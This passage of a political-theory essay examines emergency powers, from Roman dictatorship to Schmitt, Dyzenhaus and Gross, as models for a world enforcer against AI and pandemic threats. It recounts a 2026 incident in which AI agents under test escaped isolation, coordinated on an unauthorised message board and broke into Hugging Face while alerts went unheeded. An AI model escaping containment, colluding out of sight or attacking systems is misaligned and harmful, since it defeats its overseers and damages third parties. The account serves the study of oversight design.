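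Jean-Jacques Rousseau makes a similar case in *The Social Contract* (1762). He argues that it should be possible to suspend laws, because rigid ones can destroy a state in a crisis. If the government only needs to act faster, the state can concentrate power in one or two of the government's members. If the laws are the obstacle, the state can appoint a supreme chief to suspend them briefly. Rousseau's dictator can do anything except make laws. His term must be very short and impossible to extend, and Rousseau thinks the six-month limit left Roman dictators no time to plan anything beyond their task. He worries less about abuse of the office than about its overuse, since people who saw it used for elections and ceremonies might stop taking it seriously when they needed it.

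A republic can write quick responses into its ordinary law, as Baruch tried to do by fixing the penalties for atomic violations in advance, so it does not always face Machiavelli's choice between ruin and breaking the law. Machiavelli's argument is strongest for threats that nobody foresaw clearly enough to legislate for, but in those cases an emergency office is also hardest to confine to a defined task.

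### Rossiter's tests

The American political scientist Clinton Rossiter called the Roman dictatorship the most successful constitutional emergency institution in recorded history. His *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948) examines how modern democracies governed in crises and ends with eleven tests for using emergency powers legitimately.

Several of the conditions concern the start. The emergency regime must be necessary to preserve the state and its constitution, someone other than the future dictator must decide to begin it, and the government must provide in advance for its end. While it lasts, officials must act on a legal basis and alter rights and procedures no more than the crisis requires. Their measures must be temporary, the people in charge must represent every group that wants to defend the constitution, and someone must remain responsible for every action. The regime must not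 outlast the crisis, someone other than the dictator must decide to end it, and the state must then return as nearly as possible to its earlier condition.

The Roman dictatorship meets Rossiter's test for how emergency rule should begin, because a consul could not name himself dictator. It fails one of his more important tests, on how emergency rule should end, because the dictator normally ended it by resigning. The tribunes could obstruct him and he was under customary pressure to leave, but the Romans had no regular procedure for dismissing him. Yet this was the office Rossiter admired most, and it worked for three centuries. Either the test is stricter than it needs to be, or something else in Rome made up for the failure.

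### The long disuse and the Senate's final decree

After 202 BC the Romans named no dictator for about 120 years. The nineteenth-century historian Theodor Mommsen thought the quarrel over the dictator Fabius had ended the office. Fabius had avoided battle with Hannibal, and the impatient people gave his deputy Minucius equal power. Mommsen's account, in Elpenor's *Abolition of the Dictatorship*, describes the office as unpopular all along.

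More recent historians emphasise that Rome found substitutes for dictators. Its wars moved from Italy to Spain, Greece, Africa and Syria, where a dictator from the city was less useful, so Rome sent proconsuls, commanders who had a consul's power without being consul. Van den Berge compares a proconsul in his province to a dictator because nobody there could check him. At home, consuls spent more of the year in the city, and the Senate took over problems it had once left to dictators. Apparently nobody asked for a dictator even when Spartacus's slave army threatened Rome in the 70s BC.

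The Senate began to respond to violent disorder in the city with what historians call its "final decree", which told the consuls to see that the republic came to no harm. The first clear use came in 121 BC against the reformer Gaius Gracchus and his supporters. The consul Lucius Opimius had Gracchus hunted down and killed large numbers of his followers without a proper trial. The next year a tribune prosecuted Opimius before the people, who acquitted him. In 63 BC the consul Cicero relied on the decree when he executed conspirators without trial, and five years later his enemies drove him into exile for it.

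The decree lacked most of the limits on the dictator. It created no new official who would have to resign, set no term, and described its task so broadly that almost anything could fit. Legally, it was only advice, so Romans never agreed on whether it made killing a citizen lawful. The consuls who received it were often political enemies of its targets. Brewminate, a popular history site, argues that repeated use turned a measure for rare threats into a weapon in ordinary politics. That seems right, although the decree did not directly replace the dictatorship, since the first final decree came some 80 years after the last customary dictator.

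### What Sulla and Caesar changed

In 82 BC the general Sulla captured Rome in a civil war. While his soldiers killed prisoners nearby, an assembly passed a law making him dictator "for reforming the constitution of the Republic", a purpose no earlier dictator had been given. He could make laws alone, remove senators and ignore the tribunes, and according to Devereaux his office had no time limit. The German jurist Carl Schmitt later distinguished commissarial dictatorship, which defends an existing constitution, from sovereign dictatorship, which sets it aside to found a new one. Sulla claimed to be defending the existing constitution, but his powers suited a sovereign dictatorship.

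Historians disagree about how new Sulla's dictatorship was. Devereaux regards it as a different office under an old name. Wilson sees more continuity, because Sulla presented himself as a restorer and resigned when he thought he had finished. Wilson also notes that, according to the sources, Sulla's notorious lists of enemies to be killed came before his dictatorship.

Caesar followed Sulla's procedure after starting his own civil war in 49 BC. He kept having his dictatorship renewed until February 44, when he took the office with no end date. Senators murdered him the next month. Mark Antony then passed a law that made it a capital crime to propose or accept the dictatorship.

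### Did the limits fail?

Jefferson thought the Roman temporary tyrant had become a permanent one. On this view, the office was always likely to go wrong, and eventually it did. The Roman evidence gives the view some support. The limits were customs, which one law passed under threat could remove, and the old title lent Sulla and Caesar some respectability. Sulla's resignation did not undo the damage, since Caesar could still point to Sulla's example.

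But neither man gained power by being dictator. Sulla first marched on Rome as consul in 88 BC, and Caesar invaded Italy as proconsul, so both had armies before they had the title. Devereaux argues that the safeguards came from the conditions surrounding the office. Until about 200 BC soldiers were citizens on short campaigns, and a commander who served for six months had no time to make them loyal to himself. By 88 Sulla had held commands for three years in a row, and Caesar led the same army in Gaul from 58 to 50. Rousseau had reached nearly the same conclusion when he wrote that Rome's chains would be forged in its armies, not in the city.

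Livy has a story about how much a dictator depended on his soldiers. In 325 BC the dictator Papirius ordered his deputy, the Master of the Horse, not to fight while he was away, but the deputy fought anyway and won. Perseids' *Ab urbe condita* describes how Papirius called for the rods and axes to execute the deputy, who took refuge among the troops, and how the troops started to riot. Papirius eventually spared him after the people begged him to. The speeches are surely Livy's invention, but he evidently expected his readers to find it natural for an army to obstruct its commander.

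This explanation fits the order of events better than Jefferson's, but it does not prove that the formal limits were useless. No one held a customary dictatorship after long commands became normal, so nobody knows whether a six-month rule would have restrained a man with a loyal army. Other things changed over the same period, including the aristocracy's willingness to compromise, and historians cannot tell from a single case how much each change mattered. The Bryn Mawr reviewer also doubts the claim that early dictators never had loyal troops. It is fairly safe to say that the limits worked while other people controlled most of the armed force, and that there is no known case of them working otherwise.

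### Rome's conditions and a world enforcer

An enforcer that had to act within hours would need permanent forces, because it could not recruit an army after an emergency began. For the fastest threats, some of those forces would have to be automated. When the emergency ended, the enforcer's rules would tighten again, but the same organisation would keep the weapons and the surveillance. A Roman dictator, by contrast, left office, and his power returned to consuls, tribunes and senators who had kept their positions throughout.

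Founders could follow Rome and let a body that does not run the enforcer decide when an emergency begins. They could also define the task, perhaps more precisely than "for the business to be done". But Romans could usually see for themselves whether an enemy army had gone away. If the threat were a hidden laboratory or a copy of a dangerous AI system, outsiders would again need the enforcer's monitoring data to know whether it was gone.

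A six-month limit would probably do less than it did in Rome. There it stopped generals from winning their soldiers' loyalty, but automated forces have no loyalty to win. They would obey whoever controls their software from the first day, so limits would have to apply to the power to change that software, at all times and not only in emergencies. One advantage of automated forces is that they need not have a personal stake in their commander's success, whereas Sulla's soldiers followed him partly because they would have been in danger if he had lost.

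Roman soldiers could also refuse an order. Nobody had to design that check, because the soldiers were citizens with farms and votes. Builders could train automated forces to refuse orders outside the mandate, much as Neyman wants a separate AI system to verify each decision. The refusal would then depend on whoever trained the verifying system and could update it. If that were the enforcer's own staff, the check would be much weaker than the one Roman soldiers provided.

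Rome's other offices are harder to reproduce. National governments would still exist under a world enforcer and could object to its actions, as the tribunes did in Rome. But law and religion protected the tribunes, and that protection failed in 49 BC when Caesar, with an army behind him, threatened them. An enforcer strong enough to stop a great power could threaten every government in the same way.

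In some ways the enforcer resembles a proconsul more than a dictator. A proconsul had a standing force, a distant province and years in command, and nobody nearby could overrule him. To bring the enforcer closer to the dictator's position, states could keep the forces and lend them for each task. That might have been quick enough for the atomic violations Baruch had in mind, which he thought would take months to produce a bomb, but it would be too slow for a pathogen hours from release. A compromise would give the enforcer permanent forces that could only take holding actions, meaning limited, reversible steps that keep a threat from growing, such as cutting a laboratory's power. States would keep control of anything larger. Without help, the enforcer could not then defeat a great power's army, which is one of the main things Neyman wants it to do.

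## The dispute over whether law can govern the exception

An emergency office with fixed limits works only if its holder accepts that the emergency is over and leaves. The German constitutional lawyer Carl Schmitt (1888–1985) thought that careful drafting could not guarantee this. In his view, someone in every working state can decide that its laws no longer apply, and the laws cannot control that decision. He developed the idea in *Dictatorship* (1921), a history of emergency rule, and *Political Theology* (1922). If he was right, any limits written into a world enforcer's treaty would last only until the enforcer declared a serious enough emergency.

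### Commissarial and sovereign dictatorship

In a 1926 encyclopaedia entry, which the journal Endnotes has published in English, Schmitt defined dictatorship as the use of state power, free of legal constraints, to overcome an abnormal situation such as war or civil unrest. A dictator therefore always has some normal condition in mind, and Schmitt's two kinds of dictatorship differ in whether the dictator wants to restore an existing order or create a new one.

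A commissarial dictator takes office by constitutional means and suspends some rules to restore the constitutional order. The early Roman dictators are the model. A sovereign dictator abolishes the old constitution, or rules after it has gone, and uses his power to make a new one possible. Schmitt's usual example is a national assembly that governs without legal restriction after a revolution until a new constitution takes effect, as assemblies did in France in 1848 and Germany in 1919. But his definition also covers a revolutionary party that seizes power in the name of the people's "true will", promises to rule only until the people can express their will freely, and decides for itself when that time has come.

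According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt*, Schmitt thought that dictatorship and sovereignty merged in the French Revolution. Absolute monarchs had sent out agents with extraordinary powers, but the monarch decided when an emergency required them. The revolutionary governments made that decision themselves, claiming to make it on behalf of the French people while ruling them by force.

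An enforcer that suspended one of its treaty rules for a week, under a council of states that could dismiss its leaders, would be a commissarial dictator. An AI project that came to dominate the world without a treaty, as Forethought imagines, would be closer to a sovereign dictator, because it would have no world constitution to restore and would probably claim to act for humanity. Forethought's proposed consortium of democracies falls between the two. Its founders would call it interim, but if the consortium alone could decide when the interim ended, it would be in the same position as Schmitt's revolutionary party.

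### How the argument runs

Schmitt's *Political Theology* starts from the premise that legal rules can apply only in a normal situation. A law on property, for example, assumes that courts are open and that officials can find out who owns what. Schmitt says no rule applies to chaos, so someone has to create order before there can be law.

Schmitt then claims that nobody can describe an extreme emergency in advance or list the measures that will end it. A constitution can say only who should act. So when the emergency comes, someone must decide, without a rule that settles the answer, both that it exists and what to do about it. Schmitt calls this person or body the sovereign, and his book opens with the definition "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." For him, a monopoly on this final decision distinguishes the sovereign more than a monopoly on force does.

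Schmitt draws support from the sixteenth-century French jurist Jean Bodin, who asked whether a prince must consult a senate or the people before suspending a law. Bodin thought such a requirement absurd, because the prince would then rule at some times and the people at others. Schmitt admires him for reducing the matter to a choice between the prince and the people.

Schmitt's argument covers fewer cases than its reputation suggests. He reserves the word "exception" for a suspension of the entire existing order, and says that many police measures and emergency decrees fall short of it. An enforcer that raided one laboratory without the approval its treaty required would be breaking one rule while every other rule still applied. It would create an exception in Schmitt's sense if it announced that the treaty as a whole no longer bound it. Schmitt also grants that time limits, mutual control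 and lists of permitted powers make the question of sovereignty less important, but he denies that they remove it.

### Does law need a normal situation?

Schmitt's first premise is plausible for a total collapse, since a court order does nothing when the police have fled and the courts have closed. But in many of the emergencies a world enforcer would face, courts, parliaments and treaties would still be working. If a laboratory is six hours from releasing a pathogen, rules about raids can still apply to the raid. The enforcer's problem is a lack of time, which founders might solve with faster procedures.

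The premise also fits ordinary democracies poorly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that many Western countries seem to have nobody who could successfully suspend the whole legal order. They may be badly prepared for a radical emergency, but it would be strange to say they have no law. It concludes that Schmitt must instead mean that law loses its legitimacy once no sovereign guarantees normal conditions. That claim is harder to test, and one could as easily argue that law gains legitimacy when nobody can suspend it.

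Whoever declares an exception also decides what counts as normal. Schmitt himself noticed that public order looks different to a military bureaucracy, a self-governing commercial society and a radical party. In a divided country, the sovereign's decision will therefore favour one group's idea of normality and may involve suppressing the others by force. The world is more divided than any country, and one government may see training a very powerful AI model as ordinary business while another sees it as a mortal threat. An enforcer that could declare an exception would also be settling that dispute.

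### Can anyone specify an emergency in advance?

The history of emergency law only partly supports Schmitt's second premise. A French law of 1849 and a Prussian one of 1851, both of which he discusses, set out what a government could do under a state of siege. It could hand executive power to a military commander, suspend certain constitutional protections, increase the punishment for some crimes and set up special courts. The lawmakers did not know what the next uprising would look like, but they could still decide which powers the government would have.

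Schmitt could answer that such laws cover only familiar kinds of emergency. This is a fair reply, especially for a threat like Bostrom's black ball, a destructive technology that nobody has yet imagined. But founders who cannot predict what an enforcer will need to do may still be able to ban some actions outright, such as changing its own mandate or dissolving the body that oversees it.

A ban of this kind might one day forbid the only remedy. Founders might reasonably accept that risk for an enforcer, although Schmitt's side assumes that no political community would accept it when its survival was at stake. Without good estimates of either, they would have to compare a rare catastrophe that only a rewritten mandate could prevent with the standing danger of an enforcer that can rewrite its mandate whenever it says it must.

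The openness of the word "emergency" also lets governments stretch it to cover economic problems. Scheuerman (2000), in *The Economic State of Emergency*, calls Schmitt's critique of liberal theory generally misleading, but credits him with noticing by 1931 that governments had begun to treat financial crises like armed attacks. Before the twentieth century, governments hardly ever used emergency powers to manage an economic crisis as such. Between the wars, they did so in Britain, France, Germany and the United States, for both left-wing and right-wing policies, and in 1970 President Nixon declared a national emergency to end a postal strike. The powers of an enforcer created to stop pandemics and dangerous AI systems might spread in the same way if its treaty let it act on any "threat to human survival", because someone would eventually argue that a banking collapse qualified.

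### Must one person decide everything?

Schmitt concedes that a constitution can name who acts in an emergency, and this weakens his conclusion more than he allows. Legal systems contain rules of competence, which give a person or body the authority to decide, as well as rules about what the decision should be. A legislature can name an interpreter for every other rule, and people may have to accept that interpreter's final ruling even when it is wrong. A supreme court, for example, has the last word on what a statute means, but this does not put it above the law or allow it to ignore the statute.

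If lawmakers can name one decision-maker, they can also name several. George Schwab, who translated *Political Theology*, lists three questions that Schmitt asked: who decides that there is an exception, who chooses the measures, and who decides that order has returned. Schmitt gives all three powers to the same authority, but neither chaos nor unforeseen danger requires this. In Rome, the Senate and the consuls usually decided that there was an exception, and the dictator chose the measures.

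Bodin's worry about divided power applies here in another form. Suppose a council of states orders the enforcer to stand down, and the enforcer's commanders reply that the threat is still live. The treaty can provide that the council prevails, but whether the council does will depend on who controls the machines. Schmitt's argument is strongest here, as a warning that powers divided on paper may be held by a single decision-maker in practice, though it does not show that this must always be so.

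Kreuder-Sonnen finds that today's international bodies often lack a single decision-maker, and that the body with formal authority need not be the one that decides on the exception. Powerful states may use a body made up of states, or international officials may pursue their own institution's interests. Powerful states can also work informally through officials who are supposed to be independent, and so may get their way without signing anything. This supports Schmitt's habit of looking behind the legal text, but it counts against his idea of a sovereign with a monopoly on deciding the exception, since the decision may result from a mixture of formal and informal pressure.

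In an automated enforcer, the gap between formal and real control could be even wider. A treaty might give the decision to a council of 20 governments, while the engineers who update the software or the country that hosts the data centres could in practice overrule the council. Founders could learn from Schmitt to ask who would win if everyone named in the treaty disagreed. Bostrom suggests that a surveillance system should work only with permission from several independent parties, which is one way to try to prevent anyone from winning such a dispute. If that technical lock held, no one would be sovereign over the system in Schmitt's sense.

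If the lock failed, an enforcer without an equal would be freer than the rulers Schmitt had in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a human sovereign cannot suspend the law without a large and powerful group behind him. Automated forces would obey without such a group. Schmitt justified sovereign dictatorship by saying that the dictator acts for an existing people, and he thought a people becomes a political unit through its readiness to fight an enemy. Humanity as a whole has no rival group to fight, so a global sovereign dictator would probably fail Schmitt's own test of legitimacy while having more power than any ruler he described.

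### Schmitt's service to Papen and Hitler

According to Scheuerman, Schmitt was a prominent adviser to the governments of Heinrich Brüning and Franz von Papen, which relied on the emergency clauses of the German constitution between 1930 and 1933. Schmitt argued that the president, not a court, should be the guardian of the constitution. In 1932 he argued that parties hostile to the constitution, including the Nazis and the Communists, should not have an equal chance of winning power.

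Carl Schmitt joined the Nazis after Hitler came to power. He defended Hitler's killing of political opponents without trial and worked to purge German legal scholarship of Jewish influence. Rivals who thought him an opportunist forced him out of his influential position in 1936. He never repented and never held an academic post after the war.

Schmitt's Nazism does not make his premises false. Whether anyone can specify an emergency in advance does not depend on his morals, and Scheuerman, a hostile critic, uses part of his diagnosis. Scholars disagree about how closely his career and theory are connected. Some attribute his Nazism to ambition, while others think his hostility to liberalism and his antisemitism led him to it.

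But Schmitt's career does point to a weakness in his theory. He held that the sovereign is whoever can in fact suspend the law and restore order, whether or not the constitution recognises him, so a successful usurper qualifies. The theory gave Schmitt a reason to keep the Nazis out of office in 1932 but very little reason to resist them once they were in. It would likewise give people very little reason to resist a world enforcer that had escaped the limits of its treaty.

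Schmitt preferred a president to a court as guardian of the constitution. Vinx, in *Carl Schmitt and the Problem of Constitutional Guardianship*, argues that this leaves individuals and minorities without adequate protection. An enforcer that was the final judge of its own mandate would leave every small state in the same position.

### Dyzenhaus's case for legality throughout

*Legality in a time of emergency*, by the legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus, gives the most direct reply to Schmitt. Dyzenhaus argues, mainly from cases in the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada, that law has moral resources that can sustain the rule of law even when a legal and political order is under great stress. He thinks some American scholars writing after the attacks of 11 September 2001 ended up supporting Schmitt's view.

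Dyzenhaus distinguishes the rule of law from rule by law. Officials can satisfy rule by law by pointing to a statute that permits what they did, however sweeping the statute is. The rule of law also requires, among other things, that people have a real opportunity to contest decisions made against them. Britain's response to terrorism shows the difference. Parliament changed the law so that the government could detain people it considered a risk to national security, and the government formally declared in advance that it was departing from its human rights commitments. Dyzenhaus acknowledges in *The Constitution of Law* that the detainees were in some respects not in a "legal black hole", because they could challenge the finding against them before a specialist tribunal.

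David Dyzenhaus distinguishes legal "black holes", where people have no procedural rights, from "grey holes", where they have some but too few to protect them. He thinks grey holes do more damage because a thin procedure makes lawless power look lawful.

This account avoids much of Schmitt's argument about unforeseeable emergencies. A list of permitted measures can leave something out, but the law can require officials to give a reason, preserve the evidence and answer a challenge without anyone foreseeing the emergency. Legality in this sense also doesn't always require permission beforehand. An enforcer that stopped a release within four minutes could still record why it acted and face a tribunal with the power to order compensation or change the enforcer's rules.

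The argument is weakest where it moves from what law can support to what judges do. Dyzenhaus himself criticises judges who claim to uphold the rule of law when they are only upholding rule by law. Some judges have held firm, so it is possible, but founders of an enforcer would need to know how often judges do so and under how much pressure. Posner and Vermeule think judges almost always defer to the executive while an emergency lasts.

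Those judges also work in countries where governments normally obey court orders. An enforcer stronger than every state could ignore a ruling, so on Dyzenhaus's view it would have to be built to obey the law from the start. A grey hole would also be easy to create on a world scale. A tribunal that saw only the evidence the enforcer selected, and had no analysts of its own, might approve every raid and give the enforcer an unearned reputation for lawfulness.

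### Gross and breaking the law in the open

In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), Oren Gross accepts part of each position. Like Schmitt, he expects governments to do whatever they believe survival requires, even if the constitution forbids it. But he wants to keep the law intact, and he thinks bending it in a crisis damages it permanently. He argues, for example, that because many constitutional protections apply in the same way to ordinary suspects and terrorists, a court precedent that weakens them for a terrorist weakens them for everybody.

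His alternative, the extra-legal measures model, keeps the prohibition absolute, though he expects that officials will sometimes break it. An official who does so must admit openly what she did and that it was illegal. The public then decides, directly or through its representatives, whether to ratify the act or punish her. Ratification might mean a law that gives her immunity, or her re-election after a campaign in which the act was a major issue. Punishment could be prosecution, a civil suit, impeachment or the loss of her job. Even after ratification, the people she harmed may be entitled to compensation.

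Gross illustrates this with a bomb in a crowded shopping mall. The police hold the person who planted it and are certain that only torture will reveal where it is. He admits that every part of the story can be challenged, and uses it only because he expects the police would use torture. Under other approaches, they would afterwards deny it, call it something milder or claim that necessity made it lawful. A judge might also have issued a warrant for it. Gross wants torture to stay illegal and the officers to confess and risk punishment.

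Gross borrows a distinction from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum to explain why a justified act might still deserve punishment. The "obvious question" is what to do, and the "tragic question" is whether any available choice is free from serious wrong. Locke treated the first as settling the second, because he thought the people had already consented to any use of prerogative that served them. Gross wants the people to explicitly approve the particular act after it has happened.

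Gross's main historical precedent is Jefferson, who had opposed a Virginian dictatorship but changed his position as president. In 1803 Jefferson believed that the federal government had no constitutional power to buy Louisiana, but he bought it anyway and wrote that Congress must ratify an act "beyond the Constitution". By 1808 he was writing that in extreme cases the universal recourse was a dictator or martial law. Gross notices that the precedent is flawed because Jefferson made his admission about Louisiana in a private letter.

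Andrew Jackson is a better example of an official bearing the risk. While commanding troops at New Orleans in 1815, he ignored a court order to produce a prisoner and jailed the judge who issued it. A court fined him $1,000 for contempt, and President Madison declined to ratify his actions. Jackson paid the fine himself, and Congress refunded it 29 years later.

Uncertainty is the main restraint in this model. Gross argues that an official who cannot know whether the public will forgive her has a reason to break the law only when the need is very great. This seems to filter out doubtful cases well, since someone who is sure that a pathogen will kill millions will probably accept the risk of prison, while someone with a weak suspicion will not. It works poorly on fanatics, who may be just as willing to go to prison for a weak suspicion.

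The model is attractive for a world enforcer because founders could keep the treaty short by leaving out emergency clauses. A state or commander that exceeded the mandate would have to admit it instead of stretching the treaty's wording to cover the action. But international bodies have an incentive not to admit such breaches. Kreuder-Sonnen finds that, because few of them have formal emergency rules, they may admit that a crisis led them to act unusually while denying that they did anything legally exceptional.

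The model also needs an official who can suffer punishment, so an automated enforcer would need a named person to answer for its actions. Above all, the public needs the power to punish. Gross mentions that officials who tortured someone could face proceedings in foreign courts even if their own country forgave them. No foreign court could threaten an enforcer with no equal, and if the enforcer could disarm any government that voted to punish it, the vote would have no effect. Under Gross's model, the law would then remain in place, but nobody could punish violations.

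### Five questions that divide the positions

The dispute between these positions depends largely on how emergencies go in practice, and there is evidence on five of the questions involved. The first is how much speed an enforcer needs, since the case for a single quick decision-maker rests on that. The second is who can declare an emergency and who can end it, and whether that division survives a crisis or gives way to one decision-maker, as Schmitt expected. The third is whether governments let emergency powers lapse or keep renewing them, because the case for a temporary office depends on expiry dates working. The fourth is whether later review works even against people who say they have just saved the world, as Gross's position, and to a large extent Dyzenhaus's, requires. The fifth is whether AI and better-designed institutions can make the checks fast enough. If they can, an enforcer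 would have much less reason to act alone or break the law.

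## How fast a world enforcer would have to act

Some threats move too fast for anyone to check an enforcer's response to them. A missile can reach another continent in half an hour. But an epidemic takes days to double, and a forbidden AI training run may take weeks to produce anything dangerous. A review procedure too slow for a missile attack could therefore be used for a training run with little added risk.

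### Missiles and false alarms

Missiles launched from Russia could reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the coast in perhaps half that time, according to the US Congressional Research Service. In that time officers would have to detect the attack, assess it and explain the options to the president, who might have less than 10 minutes to choose one. He needs nobody's agreement to launch, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule him. Lawmakers and analysts who have debated this authority agree that he could not consult Congress during such an attack, but some argue that he could in less extreme circumstances.

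Part of this hurry comes from the way the United States has armed itself. Incoming missiles might destroy American missiles on the ground or cut the president's link to them, so he would have to decide quickly whether to launch. But launching would not stop the incoming missiles, and American submarines might survive the attack, so he could also wait. The Council on Foreign Relations describes this option as "riding out" an attack, which would give him more time and lower the risk of answering a false alarm, though a nuclear explosion on American soil would still be a catastrophe. The Institute for Defense Analyses says he could have anywhere from minutes to days, depending on the circumstances.

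An enforcer that shot down missiles in flight would also have to decide within minutes, but a false alarm would do little harm because there would be no missiles to hit. The dangerous decision is whether to strike back, and an enforcer whose forces could survive a first strike could take longer to make it.

False alarms are common. After two of them in June 1980, Hart and Goldwater (1980) reported to the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that American officers had held 147 conferences since January 1979 to assess detections that might have threatened North America. The officers referred four events to more senior people, and none was an attack. In November 1979, simulated data entered the warning computers by mistake. Ten interceptors took off, and after six minutes officials decided that there was no attack because satellites had not confirmed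 one, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*.

The June 1980 alarms came from a faulty chip that put 2s in place of zeros in the counts of incoming missiles. Bomber crews started their engines. Within minutes every command post had concluded that the data were false, because the satellites and radars had detected no missiles, the counts followed no logical pattern, and different posts were seeing different numbers. So a check can work in the short time a missile attack allows if its staff are already on duty and have independent data, and if a reversible step such as starting engines protects the forces meanwhile. Hart and Goldwater were less sure that the same officers would have recognised a real attack that began with stray data.

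### Epidemics

Early published estimates suggested that COVID-19 cases doubled every five to seven days. *Challenges in control of COVID-19* (Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues, 2021) estimated that confirmed cases in Europe doubled about every three days before governments intervened, ranging from 2.2 to 4.3 days across countries. A planner who assumed a six-day doubling time would have expected cases to grow less than threefold in nine days, but with a three-day doubling time they would have grown eightfold.

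In the Covid-19 pandemic, governments had to wait about nine days to see whether a measure was working. Infected people took several days to fall ill and several more to reach hospital, where many countries did most of their testing. Britain asked people with symptoms to isolate from 13 March 2020, and confirmed cases kept growing at the same rate for another nine days.

At this pace, waiting two days for a court would let cases grow by about 60 per cent. That is a large increase, but slow detection does more harm. *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* describes a simulated outbreak that starts with 100 exposed people. Cutting the delay in measuring cases from 14 days to two reduced total cases by 80 per cent, with slightly milder restrictions on average. This is one model, but it suggests that a government with slow testing could gain more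 from testing faster than from bypassing its parliament.

These figures describe a disease that is already spreading. A pathogen still in a laboratory has no doubling time, and an enforcer would have until its release to act.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, systems that carry out long computer tasks by themselves, could exploit security flaws. It had disabled some safeguards and meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from each other, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents communicated on a message board they had set up without permission, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

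Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August, and the intervals start at the first intrusion into Hugging Face's systems.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in training tries to get round the block on internet access and fails | 64 days before |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff on call let the test continue | 14 days before |
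| 8 July | Agents reach the internet, a day after OpenAI resumes testing | 3 days before |
| 11 July | Agents first break into Hugging Face | – |
| 12 July | Agents have administrator access to several of its computer clusters | within about a day |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 5 days after |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the attack to its own agents | 9 days after |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | 10 days after |
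| 26 August | The independent investigators publish | 46 days after |

The agents went from running their first commands on one machine to controlling several clusters in less than 13 hours. More than 50 agents joined the message board within a few hours of its first message, so their number doubled in less than an hour. It then doubled roughly once a day, reaching 1,200 after about five days. The number of agents doesn't measure damage, and some of the later growth came from OpenAI starting more agents.

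Judging by Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents broke in over a weekend and the company did not notice until the following week. Waiting for approval could not have slowed the defence that weekend, because nobody who could defend the company knew about the attack.

Once Hugging Face knew of the attack, it closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials without knowing who was responsible. Its post of 16 July still listed the model behind the attack as unknown. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, thinks there would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. An enforcer that had punished a suspect before 20 July could easily have picked the wrong one. OpenAI found the link to its own model partly by chance. When it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials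 that its investigation had turned up, it learned that Hugging Face had already revoked some of them because the attacker had taken them.

The incident gives little support to the idea that outside checks are what slow a response down. OpenAI could have stopped its own test on 27 June without asking anyone, but the staff on call investigated the alert and advised that stopping was unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier signs that the company missed or did not act on, and OpenAI accepts that some of them could, in hindsight, have prompted an earlier response. A second opinion on 27 June might have helped more than a faster decision. When another alert came on 19 July, OpenAI took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests.

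### How long checks take

Some checks have taken no more than a day when the stakes were high enough. On 2 August 1990, the day Iraq invaded Kuwait, the UN Security Council voted to condemn the invasion and demand a withdrawal. But the Council took almost four months to authorise force. Any permanent member can also veto such a resolution, as Baruch complained, and a deadline cannot remove that power.

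Legislatures can also meet quickly. Britain's House of Commons sat on 3 April 1982, a Saturday, the day after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands. The United States Congress authorised force three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Members of both bodies already knew the rules and could reach the building, advantages that a new council of states would lack in its first emergency.

Courts can act even faster, but their first decision may be poor. On 15 June 1971 the American government asked a federal judge to stop the *New York Times* publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and he issued a temporary order the same day. Four days later, after hearing evidence, he refused to extend it. Appeals kept publication on hold until 30 June, when the Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers.

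Inquiries take the longest. A full investigation of an incident like the Hugging Face attack could take weeks or months, The Decoder reports, citing METR, the research organisation that employs two of the three independent investigators of that attack.

### Weighing delay against error

A simple model can show when a check is worth its delay. It is only an illustration, and the numbers in it are invented.

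Suppose an alarm reaches the enforcer. If the threat is real, the loss is *L* if the enforcer responds at once, and it doubles with every delay of *d*. A check takes time *t*, so waiting for it raises the loss to *L* · 2^(*t*/*d*). The alarm has a chance *p* of being mistaken or abusive, and acting on such an alarm does harm *H*. The check has a chance *q* of catching such an alarm.

Averaged over many alarms, the check prevents *p·q·H* of harm per alarm. It also adds some cost whenever the threat was real. The check pays when

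*p·q·H* > (1 − *p*) · *L* · (2^(*t*/*d*) − 1)

Solving for *t* gives the longest check worth having:

*t* < *d* · log₂(1 + *p·q·H* / ((1 − *p*) · *L*))

Suppose one alarm in five is wrong (*p* = 0.2), the check catches half of the errors (*q* = 0.5), and a wrongful action does ten times as much harm as a real threat that is met immediately (*H* = 10, *L* = 1). The bracket is then 2.25, and its base-2 logarithm is about 1.17, so the enforcer should accept a check that takes up to about 1.17 doubling times.

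| The threat doubles every | Longest check worth having | Checks of the kind above that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| hour | 70 minutes | none |
| day | 28 hours | a same-day court order or first Security Council vote |
| 3 days | 3.5 days | also a vote of Congress as fast as the one in 2001 |
| week | 8 days | the same |
| month | 35 days | also a full court case as fast as the one in 1971 |

The limit rises slowly with the harm of a wrongful action. Making *H* ten times larger only raises it from 1.17 doubling times to about 3.75. But the limit is directly proportional to *d*, so a wrong guess about the speed of a threat is a serious mistake. A planner who thought COVID-19 cases doubled every six days would have accepted a seven-day check, when only 3.5 days was worthwhile.

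The answer also depends heavily on how much damage a real threat does even when the enforcer responds at once. If that damage equals the harm from a wrongful action (*L* = 10), the limit for a threat that doubles hourly drops from 70 minutes to about 10 minutes. Someone who wants the enforcer to act alone would probably argue for numbers like these, while someone who fears the enforcer would reply that *H* should be far larger, since a wrongful action might be the first step towards a permanent tyranny.

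### What the model leaves out

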